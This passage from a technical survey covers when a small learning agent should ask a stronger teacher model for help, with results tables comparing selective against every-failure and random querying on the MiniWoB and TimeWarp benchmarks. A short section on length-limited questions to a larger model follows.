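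The teacher also fails often, and the student learns nothing from those queries. The rule therefore estimates the teacher's chance of success from how often the teacher solved the most similar tasks the student had asked about before, giving more weight to closer matches. If this estimate is below about a third, the student doesn't ask. If there are too few similar tasks to judge by, the student always asks, which is the only part of the rule that resembles a novelty query.

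The table compares this rule with asking after every failure, using two standard training methods, DPO and SimPO. MiniWoB has 125 tasks, and TimeWarp has 150 longer ones.

| Benchmark and training method | Asking after every failure | Asking selectively |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 successes, 87 queries | 38 successes, 70.5 queries |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 successes, 76.5 queries | 42 successes, 55.5 queries |
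| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 successes, 105 queries | 39.5 successes, 82 queries |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 successes, 97.5 queries | 46 successes, 73 queries |

Without a teacher, the student solved 30 MiniWoB tasks and 14 TimeWarp tasks, while the teacher solved 84 and 73. Asking selectively reduced queries by about 23% on average and usually led to slightly fewer successes, though most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues also shortened the attempts before training on them. With both changes, queries fell by 22.6% and training compute by 52.1%.

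To compare the rule with random asking, Zhang and colleagues replayed 111 failures from one TimeWarp run, of which the teacher could solve 40.

| Solved tasks found | Queries with the rule | Queries at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 56.6 |
| 35 | 84 | 95.9 |

The rule beat random asking at every point up to 35 solved tasks, but the saving in queries shrank from 20.5% to 12.4% as the budget grew. With a slightly stricter threshold, it found 35 solved tasks in 79 queries, while random asking would have found about 29 in the same number. This comparison counts the useful demonstrations the student collects but does not measure how much it learns from them.

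Skipping a query is harmless in this setting because the task has already failed. If errors were irreparable and the agent had to decide before acting, a low chance that the teacher could help would be a reason to stop rather than continue alone.

### Limiting the length of the answer

The price of consulting a large language model depends on how often the agent asks and how much text the large model produces. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model first learns when to consult a larger one, and a separate small model then learns to write the questions. Each question must contain everything needed to answer it, because the larger model receives nothing else. Training also rewards questions whose answers stay below a fixed length, which encourages the question-writing model to request less detail when the budget is small.

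In the theorems on limited queries, every query counts equally and reveals a kind of information fixed in advance, either a label or the mentor's action. The theorems therefore don't show whether an agent should use its query budget for a few detailed answers or many short ones.
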